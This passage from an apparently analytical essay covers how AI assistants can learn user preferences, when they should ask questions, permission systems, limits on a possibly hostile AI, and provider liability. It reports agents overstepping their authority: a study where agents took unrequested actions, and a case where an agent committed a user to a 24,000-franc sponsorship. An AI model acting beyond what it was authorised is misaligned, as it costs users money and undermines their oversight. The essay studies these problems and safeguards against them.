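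Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. So if a provider let users decide how to teach their assistant, they would often choose the worse method. The provider could collect a few choices from every user and also accept instructions, but it would still have to decide which to follow when the two conflict. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The main results were otherwise similar for the two models.

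The delegation model suggests how much a few sample choices could help donors. Suppose the assistant has no bias and ideal gifts vary across donors with a standard deviation of 20 dollars. Each donor says what they would give in some sample cases, but mood or haste makes each answer about 20 dollars off. After one case, the assistant should choose a gift halfway between the average ideal gift across donors and this donor's answer. After two, it should move two thirds of the way from that average toward the mean of the donor's two answers.

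| Sample choices | Average loss from delegating, all donors | Loss for a donor who wants to give 32 dollars more than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 200 | 356 |
| 2 | 133 | 203 |
| 3 | 100 | 139 |
| 13 | 29 | 32 |

With ρ = 0.4, the donor in the last column expects to lose 369 by delegating. Following habit would mean losing 400, so this donor delegates if studying is expensive. Delegating is a serious mistake without any sample choices but the right decision after one, even though the donor's belief hasn't changed.

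This remedy takes users' time, and the provider has to prepare realistic cases. Charities are also harder to describe on a screen than lotteries. Choices may be misleading too, for example if donors give more in a sample case to look generous.

### Asking before acting

An assistant can also ask the user about a particular decision or leave it to them. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested an early version of this idea, in which an algorithm gave advice only when it was likely to help. They had 1,096 people estimate the risk that criminal defendants would violate the terms of their release before trial. In one group, people saw the algorithm's estimate only when a second model predicted that it would be more accurate than their own, which happened in 37% of cases. Their final estimates were off by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 42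 for people who always saw the algorithm's estimate and 44 for those who never did.

Unlike those estimates, matters of taste have no right answer, so an assistant has to work out where its user is likely to want something different from its default. In He and colleagues' model, a question is worth asking if the answer reduces the expected loss by more than the burden of answering. In the table above, the first sample choice reduces the average donor's loss by 200, the second by 67 and the third by 33. If answering is as bad as a loss of 50, the assistant should ask two questions and then act. If gifts were a tenth as large, the losses would be a hundredth as large and no question would be worth asking. But an answer about generosity can also guide later gifts, so the third question is worth asking if the assistant will make at least two gifts.

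This rule depends on how uncertain the assistant is about the user, not on what the user thinks of the assistant, so it protects people who see no need for questions. It fails if the assistant is overconfident and treats every user as average.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built such a rule into language models. The model lists what the user might want and how likely each possibility is. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its final choice. It asks the question with the largest estimated gain if that gain outweighs the burden on the user, and otherwise acts. The rule gives no value to a question whose answer wouldn't change the choice, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the user. In tests that included picking a flight for someone after seeing five of their earlier choices, the rule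 matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a similar method on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. Users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56 to 59% of these preferences with roughly a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. It even did slightly better than an agent that always asked.

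Ordinary reasoning models may not find this balance by themselves. On ambiguous factual questions, they tended to ask for less clarification when set to reason harder, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to work out the answer rather than what the user meant. So better reasoning alone may not lead an assistant to check its user's tastes.

An AI model played the user in these experiments, and real people may answer carelessly or not know what they want. The simulated users could also recognize a wrong answer. When they could correct one afterward, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method sensibly asked fewer questions and relied on corrections. A donor who hasn't studied the charity can't correct a gift as easily, so an assistant that relies on complaints may never get any.

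When one person has several assistants, their questions can also take up too much of that person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider the burden of interrupting the user, the effort of answering and the delay to each task. An assistant can sometimes spare the user by searching old records, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success and the third, after two failures, only 10%. In simulations, their method for coordinating questions reduced the total burden by 18 to 31% on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask. An assistant with other work to do should often ask early, because it can do that work while it waits.

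### When users wave decisions through

Handing a decision back to the user helps only if the user then thinks about it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, while a second had an automatic reviewer decide for them. A third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

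The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged every action, and 14 points less than the automatic reviewer. People in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The rules reduced requests for approval from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably save time when the time spent writing them was included.

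*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that in commercial agents, often the only alternative to constant requests is an automatic reviewer that users can barely control. Fewer, larger questions may work better. Users approve 97% of requests to permit single actions but reject 39% of proposed plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Similarly, a donor might think harder about a yearly giving plan than about each of 50 gifts.

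How an assistant asks also matters, because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). An assistant that asks "How much would you like to give?" therefore learns more about a donor's preferences than one that asks "Shall I send 80 dollars?" Some systems already allow more than a yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that can return control to the user, who may then change the details of an action or add information.

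### Limits on what the assistant may do

Limits on an AI assistant can protect users even if it never learns their tastes. Fudenberg and Liang compare two such limits in their model of a doctor who doesn't know whether an AI is helpful or hostile. The doctor can fix the share of patients the AI treats or restrict the data it sees.

Suppose a treatment would help four in nine patients and harm the rest, and each treated patient counts as +1 if helped and −1 if harmed. An AI that sees all the data and treats four ninths of patients averages 0.44 across all patients if it is helpful and −0.44 if it is hostile. Limiting the AI to fewer treatments reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally, so a doctor who gives more weight to the worst case than to the best should not delegate at all, whatever the limit.

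Restricting the data can improve this trade-off. Suppose the AI treats one sixth of all patients, and at least a third of any group it can single out would benefit from treatment. A helpful AI can still find patients who are certain to benefit, so it scores 0.167. A hostile AI can no longer pick only patients the treatment would harm, so it scores −0.056. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss, so delegating can be worthwhile even for a doctor who gives the worst case a weight of five eighths.

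Fudenberg and Liang recommend that a doctor delegate to an AI first in the cases where the doctor is most undecided, because a helpful AI can add a lot there and the doctor can guard well against a hostile one. Their data restrictions are hard to apply, since the doctor must know how much the data could reveal. They also leave open the case of a partly aligned AI, though a biased donation assistant is better described as partly aligned than as hostile.

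A simple way to limit the donation assistant is to set a band around the donor's usual gift to a typical charity. If the assistant chooses an amount outside the band, the gift moves to the nearest edge. The calculation below uses the charity example with an unbiased assistant and assumes that the merits of charities follow a bell curve.

| Allowed distance from the usual gift | Loss for a donor 6 dollars more generous than average | Loss for a donor 32 dollars more generous than average |
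|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars (same as habit) | 400 | 400 |
| 10 dollars | 181 | 398 |
| 20 dollars | 84 | 517 |
| No limit | 36 | 1,024 |

With a band of 10 dollars, the second donor does no worse than by giving the usual amount, and the first still gains a good deal from delegating. But the first donor would gain more without the band, so it protects users who are far from the average while leaving those close to it worse off than they would otherwise be. Unusually good charities also lose, because they can't receive much more than the donor's usual gift.

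Setting a ceiling like that of Holmström's manager requires knowing roughly which way the assistant leans. Setting a band requires knowing only the donor's usual gift, but donors who trust the assistant may not bother to set one, so it would have to apply unless they remove it. If the assistant knew the usual gift, learning from it could work better than a band, but someone else, such as the donor's bank, can enforce a band without relying on the assistant.

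### Duties on providers

The law could make providers responsible for some of the mismatch. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay that, and ended up spending almost 4,000 euros to attend.

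A California law, AB 316, prevents those who develop, modify or use an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that it acted autonomously. The law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between user and developer. Yao proposes using the record of the user's interaction with the agent to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorized. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, developers would have to build agents that check their constraints, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps with the user and keep records.

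This approach suits the Davos case better than it suits an ordinary donation. The man had authorized meetings but not a large payment. A donor who tells an assistant to choose an amount has authorized 60 dollars as much as 40, so a gift larger than the donor would like would usually still be within the instructions.

A broader argument from the economics of law is that losses should fall on whoever can prevent them at the lowest cost. A provider can run a model through thousands of decisions and compare the results with people's own choices, while a user sees only a few gifts. Liability would also strengthen the provider's weak incentive to reduce bias, because a provider that had to compensate users for losses from bias would gain from reducing even the bias users don't notice.

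Providers can reply that they don't observe each user's tastes either. Differences in taste cause losses even with an unbiased assistant, and no change to the default can remove those losses. A provider liable for the whole mismatch would have to raise its price or turn away people who seem unusual. Courts can't observe tastes either, so a donor who regretted a gift could claim to have wanted a smaller one all along.

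The reply is a good argument against compensating every disappointed user, but a weaker one against giving providers any duty, because providers can ask users about their preferences. In the earlier calculation, one sample choice halved the average loss. US investment advisers already owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's best interest, which includes forming a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. A similar duty for AI providers could require them to ask about users' preferences and record the answers. Regulators could separately test whether a default is far from what most people choose. This would divide responsibility according to what each side can know. The provider would be responsible for the model's bias and for asking about preferences, and the user would be responsible for the answers.

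Fiduciary duties also include loyalty, which means not putting one's own interests ahead of the client's. Loyalty would directly help users who don't notice that commissions influence an assistant's offers, because they would no longer need to notice. It would help less when the model's tastes differ from the user's, since a provider with no conflict of interest can still have a model that gives away too much.

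Without commissions, users would have to pay for the assistant directly. In the earlier example of a free assistant, naive users would still be better off, while sophisticated users would lose their subsidy. Enforcement would be expensive too. Few people would sue because they spent 20 dollars too much on a gift, so a regulator would have to act for many users at once, or users would have to sue collectively.
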